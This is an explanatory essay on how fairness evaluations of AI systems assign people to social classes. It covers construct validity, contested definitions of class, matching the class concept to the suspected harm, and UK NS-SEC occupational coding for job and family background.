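# Construct Validity of Disputed Social Categories in AI Fairness Evaluations

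## Why the group label in a fairness evaluation is itself a measurement

A fairness evaluation compares how an AI system treats different groups of people. An evaluator might check whether a résumé screener rejects women more often than men, or whether a chatbot suggests lower salaries to users with Black-sounding names. AI companies and academic researchers run such evaluations, and New York City requires them of employers who use software to screen job candidates.

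An evaluator has to decide who belongs to each group before comparing them. This is hard for social class because sociologists disagree about both what class is and how to measure it. Sorting people by income produces different groups than sorting them by job, and may lead to a different verdict on the system. Social scientists call such problems questions of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures what it should and supports the conclusions people draw from it.

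### Two ways of comparing groups

One common design uses the records of real people. The evaluator sorts everyone the system has assessed by group, then compares selection rates (the share of each group that got through) or error rates (the share of each group the system got wrong). In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), 100 Hispanic women apply for a job and 40 get an interview after the software has screened them, so their selection rate is 40%.

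The *disparity* is the difference between groups in such a rate. Suppose the software puts forward 30 of 100 applicants who grew up in working-class homes and 40 of 100 who grew up in professional homes. The disparity is 40% − 30%, or 10 percentage points. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a formal criterion, demographic parity, which requires the disparity to stay within a small tolerance. New York's rule instead divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Here the ratio for the working-class group is 30/40 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold in the widely used "80% rule".

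The other design needs no real applicants. The evaluator writes a prompt, changes the part that signals a group, and compares the model's answers. Economists developed the method to study employers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that otherwise identical résumés drew more call-backs with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the method to language models in place of employers, using invented candidates and 6,007 real job postings.

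In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) applied the design to advice. One of their prompts describes two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor, and one version of it includes a note to the model that the user's name is Tyrone. They used only questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, so they could count any gap between groups as bias.

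Both designs need a source for the group labels. New York's auditors must normally use historical data about applicants, and the same department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) forbids them to use imputed or inferred sex, race or ethnicity. LinkedIn could not run its own evaluations under those rules. Osoba, He and colleagues report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) that only about 6% of its US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, and that these volunteers are not representative of the rest. LinkedIn therefore uses a member's surname and location, together with census tables, to estimate the probability that the member belongs to each of six racial and ethnic categories. It adds information from the volunteers and weights outcomes by these probabilities, without assigning any member to a single group.

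Evaluators have even less to go on when the people are invented, because a fictional applicant has no race or class beyond what the prompt implies. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, acknowledges this and uses its race and gender labels as shorthand for what a name signals. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a name-based test over 66 tasks that covers two genders and four racial and ethnic groups. That test does not include class, and New York's rule does not require it either.

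### Income as a stand-in for status

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) gives the most useful account of assigning these labels. It brought to computer science a vocabulary that quantitative social scientists had used for decades. A *construct* is an abstract property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer. An *operationalization* is the concrete rule or procedure for measuring it. A *proxy* is an observable property that researchers use in the construct's place.

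Their running example is socioeconomic status (SES), a person's social and economic position relative to others. Nobody can read it off a person as they might read off height. (Even height takes some deciding, as Jacobs and Wallach point out: do shoes count, and what about someone who uses a wheelchair?) The simplest way to measure status is to let income stand in for it. Write *s* for a person's status, *i* for their true income and *î* for the income that appears in the data. The model then has two parts:

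- *s* = *i* (status is the same thing as income)
- *î* = *i* (the recorded income is the true income)

Together they give *s* = *î*, or status equals measured income. An evaluator who splits a dataset at the median income and calls the halves "low status" and "high status" has assumed nearly the same thing, probably without writing it down.

Writing out the assumptions makes them easier to doubt. The first line implies that two people with the same income have the same status, whatever their savings, schooling or occupation. It also implies that an extra thousand pounds adds as much status to a millionaire as to a cleaner. Jacobs and Wallach mention other links, such as *i* = 4*s*², under which status rises with the square root of income, so each extra pound adds less status. They also mention a random version, in which two people of equal status may earn different amounts. An evaluator can't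 determine from a payroll file which of these is right.

The second line fails in more ordinary ways. The United Kingdom's Universal Credit system added up the wages a claimant received within a one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 a month, on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits.

These errors distort group comparisons most when they differ between the groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Averaging over many people does not remove this error, so an evaluator comparing the men's and women's reported heights would mistake part of it for a real difference.

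### Reliability and validity, tried on income

Jacobs and Wallach offer two kinds of checks on such assumptions, *reliability* and *validity*. A reliable measurement gives similar outputs for similar inputs and stays the same over time if the construct has not changed. Universal Credit failed this check because the same salary produced a different income figure depending on the day a claim began. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliability from validity by the type of error. Random error makes repeated measurements disagree and is a problem of reliability, while systematic error pushes them all in the same direction and is a problem of validity. For example, a tax record may report a person's income with perfect consistency and still be a poor measure of their socioeconomic status.

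*Construct validity* has seven aspects in their scheme, and income does well on some of them.

The measure has *face validity* because it ranks chief executives above baristas, and face validity requires only that measurements look plausible. Jacobs and Wallach describe face validity as a sniff test that is necessary but weak.

*Content validity* means that the operationalization captures the whole substance of the construct. Income alone falls short as a measure of status because it omits wealth, education and occupation, which also bear on status. Their counterexample is an artist with a great deal of wealth and a low income, who should rank higher than her income suggests.

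Adding the missing components would not be enough, because content validity also covers structure, meaning how the components combine and relate to the construct. The random model above treats income as an effect of status, much as a ruler reading is an effect of height. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* (Antonoplis, 2022) argues instead that status summarizes the resources a person has. On this view, people gain status by graduating from college, rather than graduating because they already have high status. If this is right, standard factor analysis is the wrong tool for combining the indicators, because it looks for a hidden common cause behind them.

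*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct that have themselves been validated. The US National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics has a measure of socioeconomic status that combines income with wealth, education, occupation, family size and other factors. Income alone would agree with it somewhat, and the people on whom the two measures disagree would show what income misses. The other measures need to be validated because two risk scores that both count arrests as crimes will agree closely while sharing the same fault.

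A measure has *discriminant validity* if it does not capture constructs it should not, though it may still correlate with them. In the United States, socioeconomic status is closely connected with race and somewhat connected with gender, so a good measure of status should reflect both links. Jacobs and Wallach would worry about an income measure that lined up perfectly with gender or had no connection with race.

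*Predictive validity* is the extent to which the measurements predict related things that did not go into them. Income would predict shopping habits and media appearances fairly well, at least at both ends of the scale. *Hypothesis validity* is the extent to which the measurements support what researchers already believe about the construct, such as that people of lower status have worse health. Income mostly does, but students from wealthy families are an exception because they have low incomes but good health and good access to doctors. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the border between the two is blurry, and some disciplines merge them.

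The last aspect, *consequential validity*, concerns what happens when people act on the measurements. For example, Universal Credit claimants with irregular paydays went short of money. In a fairness evaluation the harm is less direct. A bank might compare loan decisions by income, find no gap and announce that it treats all classes alike, even though it has not tested that claim.

Construct validity has no fixed threshold. Jacobs and Wallach regard it as a matter of degree, which a researcher supports by argument, and income could be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Many researchers skip the argument. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

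A disparity is calculated from two measurements, the outcome and the group, and either can be wrong. Most of the harms that Jacobs and Wallach discuss come from mismeasured outcomes. Their strongest example is a model that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted the future cost of each patient's care from past costs and used that prediction as a proxy for need. Because Black patients had had less access to care at the same level of need, their past costs were a poor guide to their need, and they made up only 18% of the patients picked. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds that a model can satisfy the usual criteria for equal treatment of groups while predicting the wrong quantity. Jacobs and Wallach discuss the measurement of groups only briefly. They prefer that people report their own race or gender, and they regard inferring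 either one as fraught even when done with care.

### A bad measurement or a disputed concept

Evaluators can disagree about the wealthy artist's status for two different reasons. In the first case, one evaluator places her in the low-status group because the file lists her teaching wages but omits her royalties. Better records would correct that. In the second case, both evaluators have complete records, but one holds that a large inheritance puts her near the top, while the other holds that her position depends on how she earns her living, not on the inheritance. More records won't settle this disagreement, because the evaluators already agree on all the facts about her. In both cases, however, a spreadsheet would list the artist as "low" in one column and "high" in another.

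Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between the broad range of meanings a word carries, the explicit definition a researcher adopts, and the instrument used to measure it. People can then argue about whether the definition is right (a conceptual debate) separately from whether the instrument fits the definition (an operational debate). If two instruments share a definition but give different results, at least one of them is faulty. If they rest on different definitions, the disagreement may come from the definitions, the instruments or both. Wallach and her colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the word to the instrument, which leaves no way to tell where a disagreement comes from.

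COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Julia Angwin and fellow journalists showed that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, and later papers proved that no such tool can satisfy both standards when the groups' underlying rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach read the dispute as a disagreement about values, argued in statistical terms, between two sides with different ideas of what fairness is. They call fairness, race and gender "essentially contested", meaning that each has several theoretical understandings, some of them in conflict, which vary with context.

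They do not extend this to status. They write that most of their example constructs are "(relatively) uncontested", and the one possible exception they name is how much a patient benefits from care. This seems to conflict with what sociologists have written about class. Erik Olin Wright (2003) began his encyclopedia entry *Social Class* by remarking that few concepts in sociological theory are more contested. He found that people used the word to answer five different questions, and he quoted colleagues who wanted to drop it. The main rival ways of assigning people to classes draw on the ideas of John Goldthorpe and Pierre Bourdieu, who disagree about which resources count.

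Jacobs and Wallach can be partly defended on the grounds that they were writing about status, which is usually a rank, and that a rank is simpler than a class. But their own list of what shapes status includes cultural capital, a notion that Bourdieu made central and that a narrowly economic account would leave out.

Socioeconomic status (SES) is also less settled than it looks. Antonoplis reviewed 152 psychology articles from 2000 to 2019 and found that about four in five never defined SES, although the articles measured it in 147 different ways. The choice of measure could reverse a result. Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2016 and reported less stress, while Americans with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton and reported more stress. More recently, *Home, school, and the hidden cost of parental mental health* still found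 no universally accepted definition of childhood SES. SES may be less contested than fairness, but it is contested enough to change the outcome of an evaluation.

Class, then, is a *contested category* because informed people disagree about its meaning, so better data alone would not settle how to measure it. This disagreement weakens the validity checks, because most of them depend on something already agreed. Content validity requires an agreed list of contents, convergent validity requires another measure that is already trusted, and hypothesis validity requires a finding that everyone accepts. For example, the wealthy artist counts against income as a measure only for someone who already believes that wealth is part of status.

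Some research traditions require agreement on a single understanding of a construct before anyone can claim to have captured its content. Jacobs and Wallach side with those that only require researchers to state which understanding they are measuring. For class, that seems the only workable rule, because sociologists are unlikely to agree on one meaning. An evaluator then has to choose a meaning of class, and defend it for the question at hand, before she looks for a proxy.

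## Deciding what class must mean for the question being asked

An evaluator comparing social classes can choose from at least five meanings of "class", and the same person can fall into different groups depending on the meaning chosen.

Class can mean a position in employment relations. John Goldthorpe, whose ideas underlie the United Kingdom's official classification, separates employers from employees. He then divides employees into those who exchange labour for a wage and those in a "service relationship", a looser arrangement that usually brings more security.

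Class can also mean a stock of resources. Pierre Bourdieu counted money and property, but also cultural capital (tastes, manners and qualifications that bring advantage) and social capital (useful connections). Savage, Devine and colleagues (2015) defend a version of this view in *On social class, anno 2014*. They focus on assets that let their owners store up advantages, convert them and pass them on. Someone who has never had a paid job but lives off investments can therefore rank among the highly privileged, which an employment-based account has trouble explaining.

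In more popular usage, class means a person's rank relative to others. When American politicians promise "middle-class tax cuts", Wright points out, they mean cuts for people in the middle of the income distribution. The ranking may instead be by esteem, which the sociologist Max Weber called status and distinguished from class.

The other two meanings of class depend on what people think. One is the identity a person claims, and the other is the judgement others make about her. Wright covers both with one question about how people place themselves and others within a structure of inequality. An evaluator has to separate them, because a language model has no access to the class an applicant identifies with unless she states it, but it may infer one from the name of her school.

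Each meaning can apply to a person's current position or to her class origin, the position of the household in which she grew up. That makes ten possible labels. Here is how they might come out for an invented solicitor whose father drove a bus:

| Meaning of class | Her position now | Her class origin |
|---|---|---|
| Employment relations | Salaried professional in a secure job | Child of an hourly-paid employee |
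| Resources | Good salary, law degree, lawyers for friends | Rented home, no graduates in the family |
| Rank | Top tenth of earners | Bottom third of households |
| Identity | Calls herself middle class | Says she comes from a working-class family |
| Perception by others | Clients see a lawyer | Colleagues notice her accent |

### A lender, a CV screener and a chatbot

The right label depends on what the evaluator suspects the system of doing.

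Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and an evaluator suspects that the model gives lower scores to hourly-paid workers than to salaried workers who repay just as reliably. Class here means the applicant's current position in employment relations. Income would be a poor choice of definition because a bank has good reason to consider it.

In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) divide unfairness into a harm or benefit, the "morally decisive" factors that can justify treating people differently, and the "morally arbitrary" factors that cannot. By their definition, a system is fair if people who are alike on the decisive factors have the same prospects, whatever their arbitrary ones. For a loan, the decisive factor is presumably the ability to repay, which depends partly on income. If an evaluator also defines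 class by income, she will have little class difference left to study when she compares only applicants who are equally able to repay.

She could also miss a real gap. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate invented applicants for a $10,000 loan. Every applicant had an income of $50,000, savings of $5,000 and a credit score of 680. An undergraduate degree still raised the average rating by 1.54 points on a 100-point scale. Chupilkin treats the degree as education, not class, but most resource-based accounts of class include education. An audit by income would have missed this effect because every applicant had the same income. The effect is small, and a lender might say that graduates are safer borrowers, but the claim that a degree is a decisive factor for loans would need its own evidence.

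A law firm's software that reads CVs, including schools and hobbies, may reward signs of a privileged upbringing. Rivera and Tilcsik (2016), in *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, tested whether human recruiters do this. ABA Journal's *Like polo and sailing?* describes the 316 fake applications they sent to law firms. Higher-class applicants listed sailing, polo and classical music, while lower-class ones listed track and field, pick-up soccer and country music.

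These applicants were all law students, so a label based on current occupation would have put them all in the same class. They were also fictitious, so recruiters could respond only to the upbringing they inferred. Perceived class origin is therefore the meaning that fits this case. A real applicant from a poor family who had taken up sailing would presumably have benefited from the same inference.

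Language models can respond to the same kind of detail. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set up hiring committees of several AI agents and gave them real CVs with altered universities, cities and hobbies. Under some committee designs, the agents used these details in judging ability or fit, even though final hiring rates looked comparatively balanced.

The chatbot case is harder because "worse answers for some users" could describe two harms. One is that the chatbot infers that a user is poor and gives less ambitious answers. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) describes something like this. Models recommended universities to "high-class" and "low-class" profiles, and one model, Mistral, gave the low-class profiles recommendations with a 41% lower reputation score. The models were responding to perceived class, as in the CV case.

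The other possible harm is that people with fewer resources get worse answers because they use chatbots differently, whatever the chatbot infers about them. To study this harm, an evaluator needs information about the actual users, such as their own sense of rank or their cultural resources. *The AI Gap* (2025) grouped people by where they placed themselves on the MacArthur scale, a ladder of social standing. Those on the lowest three rungs used chatbots less often, and more for generic tasks such as brainstorming and general-knowledge questions. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) uses cultural resources instead. It gathers the writing of higher-status people by searching Reddit and YouTube for hobbies such as golf and sailing, partly because rich people rarely discuss their wealth. This method finds people with upper-class hobbies,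 some of whom may not be rich.

No single class label works for all of these systems. Current occupation suits the lender but can't distinguish between law students. Perceived upbringing suits the CV screener, but a loan file may not list the hobbies that suggest it. Asking people to place themselves on a social ladder works for a chatbot's users but not for invented job applicants.

Different class labels can produce different results even within one task. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six models to advise on school students and varied how the prompt described them. When the prompt gave almost no other information and the task was planning for life after graduation, "low-income" students scored 0.59 points below an unlabelled student on a four-point scale, and "affluent" students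 scored 0.39 above. "Working-class" students fared much like low-income ones, but "first-generation" students received slightly favourable treatment overall. Adamczyk and colleagues classify "first-generation" as an immigration background, but American schools also use it for students whose parents did not go to college, which is a matter of class origin. An evaluator who tested only this label might conclude that the models favour students from less educated families.

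### The argument from purpose

The reasoning behind these matches has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What justifies a way of sorting people into classes is what it helps to explain.
2. The purpose of a fairness evaluation is to find out whether a suspected harm is happening.
3. So an evaluator should choose the concept of class that best shows whether the harm is happening and to whom.

The first premise comes from Mills's *The Great British Class Fiasco*, which attacks a seven-class model that Savage and colleagues proposed. Mills thinks people may build any typology they like, but must say what it is for and show that it is "fit for purpose". Market researchers can mix age, lifestyle and attitudes in their customer segments because they only want to predict who will buy. Goldthorpe's classes are justified as a stand-in for details of employment contracts that general surveys have no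 room for.

Wright, in *If “class” is the answer, what is the question?*, reaches a similar view without the hostility. He adds a question about what divisions produce open conflict to the five in his encyclopedia entry, and argues that rival concepts of class suit different questions. A researcher can follow Weber when studying mobility, Bourdieu when studying lifestyles and Marx when criticizing capitalism. Wright also says that a concept fails if it explains little about the main question it was built for, and that either the definition or the theory behind it then needs to change.

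One might object that usefulness cannot settle what class really is. Jacobs and Wallach's phrase "essentially contested" comes from the philosopher Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Gallie imagined a championship with no points or judges, in which each team has its own style and its supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. The supporters can argue forever, with good reasons on every side. He thought people disputed the concepts of art and democracy in the same way.

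Class fits Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts only loosely. He required such a concept to be "appraisive", meaning that it credits someone with a valued achievement, and a category in an official occupational classification does not do that. In a footnote, he considers classifications of plain facts that have several dimensions and says it would be absurd to prefer one to another without specific evidential or methodological reasons. The purpose of an evaluation is a methodological reason. The argument is weaker against Marxists, for whom class involves exploitation and so already contains a moral judgement. An evaluator can't refute them by pointing to the purpose of her audit.

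The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier turned this kind of choice into a procedure, on which Wallach and colleagues later drew. *Measurement Validity* (2002) has four levels, which for the CV screener would look like this:

- The *background concept* is everything that people mean by class.
- The *systematized concept* is the meaning the evaluator adopts, here the upbringing that a reader would infer from a CV.
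- The *indicators* are the rules for measuring it, such as counting polo and sailing as signs of a higher-class upbringing.
- The *scores* are the labels that each CV ends up with.

Adcock and Collier judge validity by whether the scores capture the systematized concept. A debate about whether polo is a good sign of a privileged upbringing is therefore operational, while a debate about whether class is really about jobs is conceptual. They advise researchers not to claim that the background concept rules out every rival definition, and to justify their choice of definition by the goals and context of their research.

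In a later essay, Adcock defends this advice against some critics who had complained that it ignored how the people under study understand themselves. He replies that he and Collier had allowed for cases in which researchers need to adopt those people's viewpoint. This could be a reason for an evaluator to use the class identity that chatbot users claim.

The evaluator must still choose among meanings of class that are plausible given established usage. Without that restriction, the argument from purpose would let an evaluator define class as whatever a model happens to penalize. People who write three-page CVs, for example, are not a class just because a screener gives those CVs lower scores.

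Some evidence supports matching the concept closely to the harm. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) cites a study of how people responded to a case of hair discrimination at work. Attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted the responses better than general attitudes to Black people did. By the same logic, an evaluator should learn more about a lender that dislikes irregular pay from the category "hourly-paid worker" than from "low status".

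The second premise is the weaker one. A company that monitors a general-purpose chatbot may have no particular harm in mind and want to know whether anything is going wrong. In that case the argument doesn't identify a single concept of class, and the company would do better to try several.

### Whether class can be isolated

Savage and colleagues would object to treating class as something an evaluator can vary while holding everything else fixed. They distinguish three meanings of class that are more general than the five above.

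Savage and colleagues attribute to Mills the idea of class as a discrete variable, which researchers separate from others such as gender, age and ethnicity to measure its net effect. They are more interested in class *formation*, in which several inequalities combine to produce a group with a social existence of its own. Their example is the English working class, which in E. P. Thompson's history grew out of craft skills, state repression and the tradition of the "freeborn Englishman". Class can also be an "ideological contradiction" of democratic capitalism. People believe that everyone is as good as anyone else while living with large inequalities, so they are fascinated by class but resist being assigned to one. Savage and colleagues conclude that any class scheme will cause offence. Jacobs and Wallach's preference for self-reported race and gender may therefore be hard to extend to class.

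If classes are formations, then changing the hobbies on a CV may not have one effect that an evaluator can call the effect of class. Rivera and Tilcsik's results support this. Their applications drew 22 interview invitations:

| | Higher-class cues | Lower-class cues |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 | 1 |
| Women | 3 | 5 |

Higher-class applicants got 16 invitations and lower-class applicants got 6, but only men benefited from seeming higher-class. Rivera and Tilcsik also ran a survey experiment and interviewed lawyers. They found that higher-class women were stereotyped as less committed to demanding careers, which cancelled out the benefit these women got from seeming to fit in.

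Such interactions do not always appear. White men without degrees got the lowest average loan rating in Chupilkin's experiment, 75.87, against an overall average of 77.29. Each effect is the difference in average rating between two equal halves of the sample, so if the effects simply add up, this group's rating should be the overall average minus half of the effects for education (1.54), race (0.94) and gender (0.53). That gives about 75.8, so the group's low rating looks like the sum of three small disadvantages.

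The argument from purpose is consistent with both results, because it doesn't require the concept to be a single variable. If the suspected harm falls on higher-class women, the evaluator should compare higher-class women with everyone else, though this makes the groups smaller and the estimates noisier. At a minimum, she should check whether a class gap is similar for men and women before she reports one figure for both.

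Another objection from Savage and colleagues is harder to answer. They argue that Goldthorpe's categories only group people with similar employment contracts, and that calling them classes adds nothing without a theory of how some people gain advantages over others. An evaluator might accept this. A bank's audit could report results for "hourly-paid workers" without using the word "class" and still give the bank the information it needs.

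### Flattering labels and incomparable results

Letting evaluators choose the label also makes it easier for them to cheat. Suppose a model treats classes unequally, and a test under any one label has an 80% chance of detecting it. If results under the ten labels in the solicitor's table were independent, all ten tests would detect the problem with probability 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. A company that tried every label would then have about an 89% chance of finding at least one reassuring result to publish. Real labels overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but companies would still be tempted to try several labels and publish the most reassuring result.

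The natural remedy is for the evaluator to write down the suspected harm, the concept and the rule for assigning people before she sees any results, and to publish them with the findings. This seems to conflict with Adcock and Collier, who allow researchers to revise a concept when the scores surprise them. An evaluator can do both if she reports the results under the original concept and uses the revised one only in the next evaluation.

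A company that fixes the label in advance can still choose to investigate only harms it expects not to find. A bank might audit for bias against hourly-paid workers because it is confident there is none, and never check for bias against applicants without family wealth. Someone outside the bank needs a say in which harms it investigates. New York's rule provides this for race and sex by naming the categories that auditors must compare. Contexts' *Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs* notes that class is not a protected status under US employment law, so American employers have less guidance on it.

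Purpose-made labels also make studies hard to compare. If one evaluation sorts people by their parents' jobs, and another sorts them by their hobbies and finds less bias, a reader can't tell whether the second model is fairer or the second label is a weaker signal of class. Morehouse and colleagues describe a similar conflict over gender. In one study, language models consistently paired men's names with jobs such as surgeon, while in another, a model gave equivalent scores to men's and women's résumés of similar quality. They suggest using such conflicts to learn where a bias appears and where it does not. This is much easier when both studies use the same definition of the group.

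A partial solution is to add one common measure, such as the United Kingdom's official occupational classification, alongside the label chosen to suit the harm being studied. The evaluator would base her verdict on the chosen label and use the common measure to compare her results with other studies. The main risk is that readers look only at the common measure. Savage and colleagues already complain that the official classification has a monopoly as the public measure of class in Britain.

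The extra measure is easy to add when the evaluator can survey real users. With invented applicants, she would have to add an occupation to the prompt, or a parent's occupation if the common measure were class origin. Few people put a parent's job on a CV, so a model might react to how unusual the line is as well as to the class it signals.

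## Assigning class by occupation

The National Statistics Socio-economic Classification (NS-SEC) is the official classification that could serve as a common measure. It is an *occupational class schema*, a rule that assigns people to classes by their job and employment status. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) based it on a schema by Goldthorpe, and it has been available for official surveys since 2001. It suits an evaluator who defines class as a position in employment relations. Her main difficulty will be missing data, because CVs and user records often omit facts needed to assign a class.

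### Contracts instead of skill

NS-SEC begins by separating three kinds of worker. Employers buy other people's labour, employees sell theirs to an employer, and the self-employed do neither. David Pevalin, in *Socio-economic classifications*, puts employees at more than 80% of the workforce, so the schema has to divide them further. Pevalin, who led the latest revision of NS-SEC, describes three broad kinds of contract:

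- In a *service relationship*, the employee uses expertise or delegated authority on the employer's behalf. In return she gets a salary, security and the prospect of a career. Senior managers and higher professionals are the clearest cases.
- Under a *labour contract*, the employee exchanges a set amount of work or time for a wage, usually under close supervision.
- *Intermediate* contracts combine the two, and are typical of clerical jobs and some technical, sales and service jobs.

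The first two also have weaker versions, which the schema uses to separate junior managers from senior ones and supervisors from the workers they supervise.

The categories describe positions rather than the people in them. They do not measure skill or prestige, and ONS deliberately kept the word "skill" out of their names. In its tables, a stonemason who works for an employer has a "routine" occupation, while a paramedic has an "intermediate" one. "Routine" here means only that stonemasons typically have a basic labour contract.

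According to *A New Model of Social Class* (Savage, Devine and colleagues, 2013), Britain's earlier official classification ranked people by "standing within the community" until 1980 and then, at least in name, by skill.

NS-SEC class numbers are closer to names than to scores. Class 4, for example, contains small employers and the self-employed, who are not halfway between Class 1 and Class 7 in any useful sense. ONS recommends analysing the classes with statistical methods for unordered categories. An evaluator who correlates a model's ratings with the numbers 1 to 7 assumes a ranking that is not part of the theory behind NS-SEC.

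### From a job title to a class

The full method works like this:

1. A coder reads the person's job title, duties and industry, and matches them to one of 412 "unit groups" in the Standard Occupational Classification 2020 (SOC 2020), the official list of occupations.
2. Further questions establish which of seven employment statuses the person has: large employer, small employer, self-employed without employees, manager in a large organization, manager in a small one, supervisor or other employee. "Large" means 25 or more employees.
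3. The coder looks up the unit group and the status in a table, which gives one of 13 categories, L1 to L13. A fourteenth, L14, is for people who have never worked or have been unemployed for a long time.
4. The 14 categories combine into eight, five or three classes.

Professionals are a partial exception, which Pevalin sums up as "A professional is a professional, is a professional." A solicitor stays among the higher professionals (L3) whether she is an employee, is self-employed without staff, or employs fifty people. Lower professionals keep their category if they employ a few people, but move to L1 once they employ 25.

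For a care worker, employment status matters much more:

| Care worker's status | Category | Eight classes | Five classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | L12, semi-routine | 6 | 5 | 3, routine and manual |
| Supervisor | L10, lower supervisory | 5 | 4 | 3, routine and manual |
| Self-employed, no employees | L9, own account | 4 | 3 | 2, intermediate |

The employee is classed as semi-routine because ONS describes such work as needing at least some discretion. The boundary is narrow, since ONS classes animal care workers, who are in a nearby unit group, as routine (L13). Their supervisors, and those who are self-employed, get the same categories as in the table above.

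A supervisor must have formal responsibility for other employees' work, so looking after residents would not count. SOC 2020 also has a separate unit group for senior care workers, so a promotion can change both the job code and the status. If the self-employed carer took on ten staff, she would move to L8. With 25, she would be a large employer and fall in Class 1 of every version.

Each way of combining the categories hides some distinctions. The eight-class version puts a self-employed carer who works alone in the same class as the owner of a 20-person care agency, even though the underlying theory starts by separating employers from the self-employed. ONS argues that most small employers probably have only a few staff and resemble people who work alone.

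The five-class version merges semi-routine with routine occupations, and higher with lower managers and professionals. The three-class version also groups supervisors with the workers they supervise, and the self-employed with clerical employees as "intermediate", a label the longer versions use only for clerical and similar employees. ONS made the three-class version for users who wanted something like the old manual/non-manual divide. It thinks a four-class version that keeps the self-employed separate would be better in some ways.

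Merging Classes 3 and 4 can conceal a large disparity. Suppose a CV screener passes 40% of applicants in Class 3, the clerical group, and 20% of those in Class 4, the self-employed group. These classes made up about 13% and 10% of workers in the 2019 survey that ONS used for the latest revision. With the same mix of applicants, the merged class would have a pass rate of about 31%, and a reader could not tell from it that self-employed applicants passed half as often as clerical ones.

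### People without a current job

Many adults have no current job to classify. England's 2021 census table, *ts062 ns sec*, counts 3.5 million full-time students and 3.9 million people who had never worked or were long-term unemployed. Together they made up about 16% of residents aged 16 and over.

ONS puts full-time students in a separate category outside the NS-SEC classes. Researchers who want to include students normally assign them the class of their family household. The law students in Rivera and Tilcsik's hiring experiment would therefore have had only their parents' class under NS-SEC.

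ONS lets researchers set the threshold for long-term unemployment at six months, a year or two years, or drop the category and classify unemployed people by their last main job. A receptionist who lost her job eight months ago counts as long-term unemployed (Class 8) under a six-month rule, but stays in Class 6 with other semi-routine workers under a one-year rule.

How an evaluator classifies unemployed applicants could determine her result. Suppose a screener marks down everyone who has been out of work for more than six months. If the evaluator puts people in Class 8 after six months without work, all these applicants fall in that class and she finds a large class disparity. If she classifies them by their last jobs, they are spread across Classes 1 to 7 and the disparity could nearly disappear.

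By convention, retired people, people looking after a home, and people who are sick or disabled usually keep the class of their last main job. ONS warns researchers, particularly those studying health, not to count permanently sick people as long-term unemployed.

Researchers can also classify a whole household by one member, the *household reference person*. This is whoever owns or rents the home or is otherwise responsible for it. If several people share that responsibility, it is the one with the highest income, or the oldest if their incomes are equal. If our receptionist had a joint mortgage with a better-paid solicitor, she would be in Class 6 as an individual and in Class 1 as part of a household. An evaluator could reasonably use the household class for joint mortgages, but it would make little sense for job applications.

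### Class origin from a parent's job

British surveys measure class origin by asking about the household the respondent grew up in. The Government Statistical Service's *Socio-economic background harmonised standard* (2023) has questions about the main or highest earner when the respondent was about 14. The respondent reports whether that person was an employee or self-employed, how large their workplace was, whether they supervised anyone, and which of five broad types of job they had. The answers convert to the five- or three-class version of NS-SEC without a trained coder.

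Employers found a similar set of questions difficult to analyse. The Social Mobility Commission's *Simplifying how employers measure socio-economic background* (2020) therefore offers them a single question about the main earner's occupation. Each answer maps to a professional, intermediate or lower socio-economic background. To make up for dropping the questions about employment status, the commission added an answer for owners of small businesses. The solicitor from the earlier example would have a lower background if her father had driven a bus for a company, but an intermediate one if he had owned a taxi.

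The two methods classify families without a working main earner differently. The commission assigns a lower background to people whose main earner was long-term unemployed. It says this rule affects about 4% of England's population and admits that the group could include some very wealthy people. The Government Statistical Service instead reports respondents whose main earner was not working as a separate category. An evaluator who compares results from the two methods could mistake this difference for a change in the system's behaviour.

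The commission estimates that dropping the extra questions assigns 12–15% of people the wrong background, but neither figure comes from a test of the commission's question. The 12% comes from ONS's comparison of its full method with one that uses only job codes, and the 15% is roughly the share of British workers who are self-employed. The commission expects the new answer for small businesses to reduce the error, and decided that a field test would be poor value for money. It says the error is likely to overstate how many people come from lower backgrounds.

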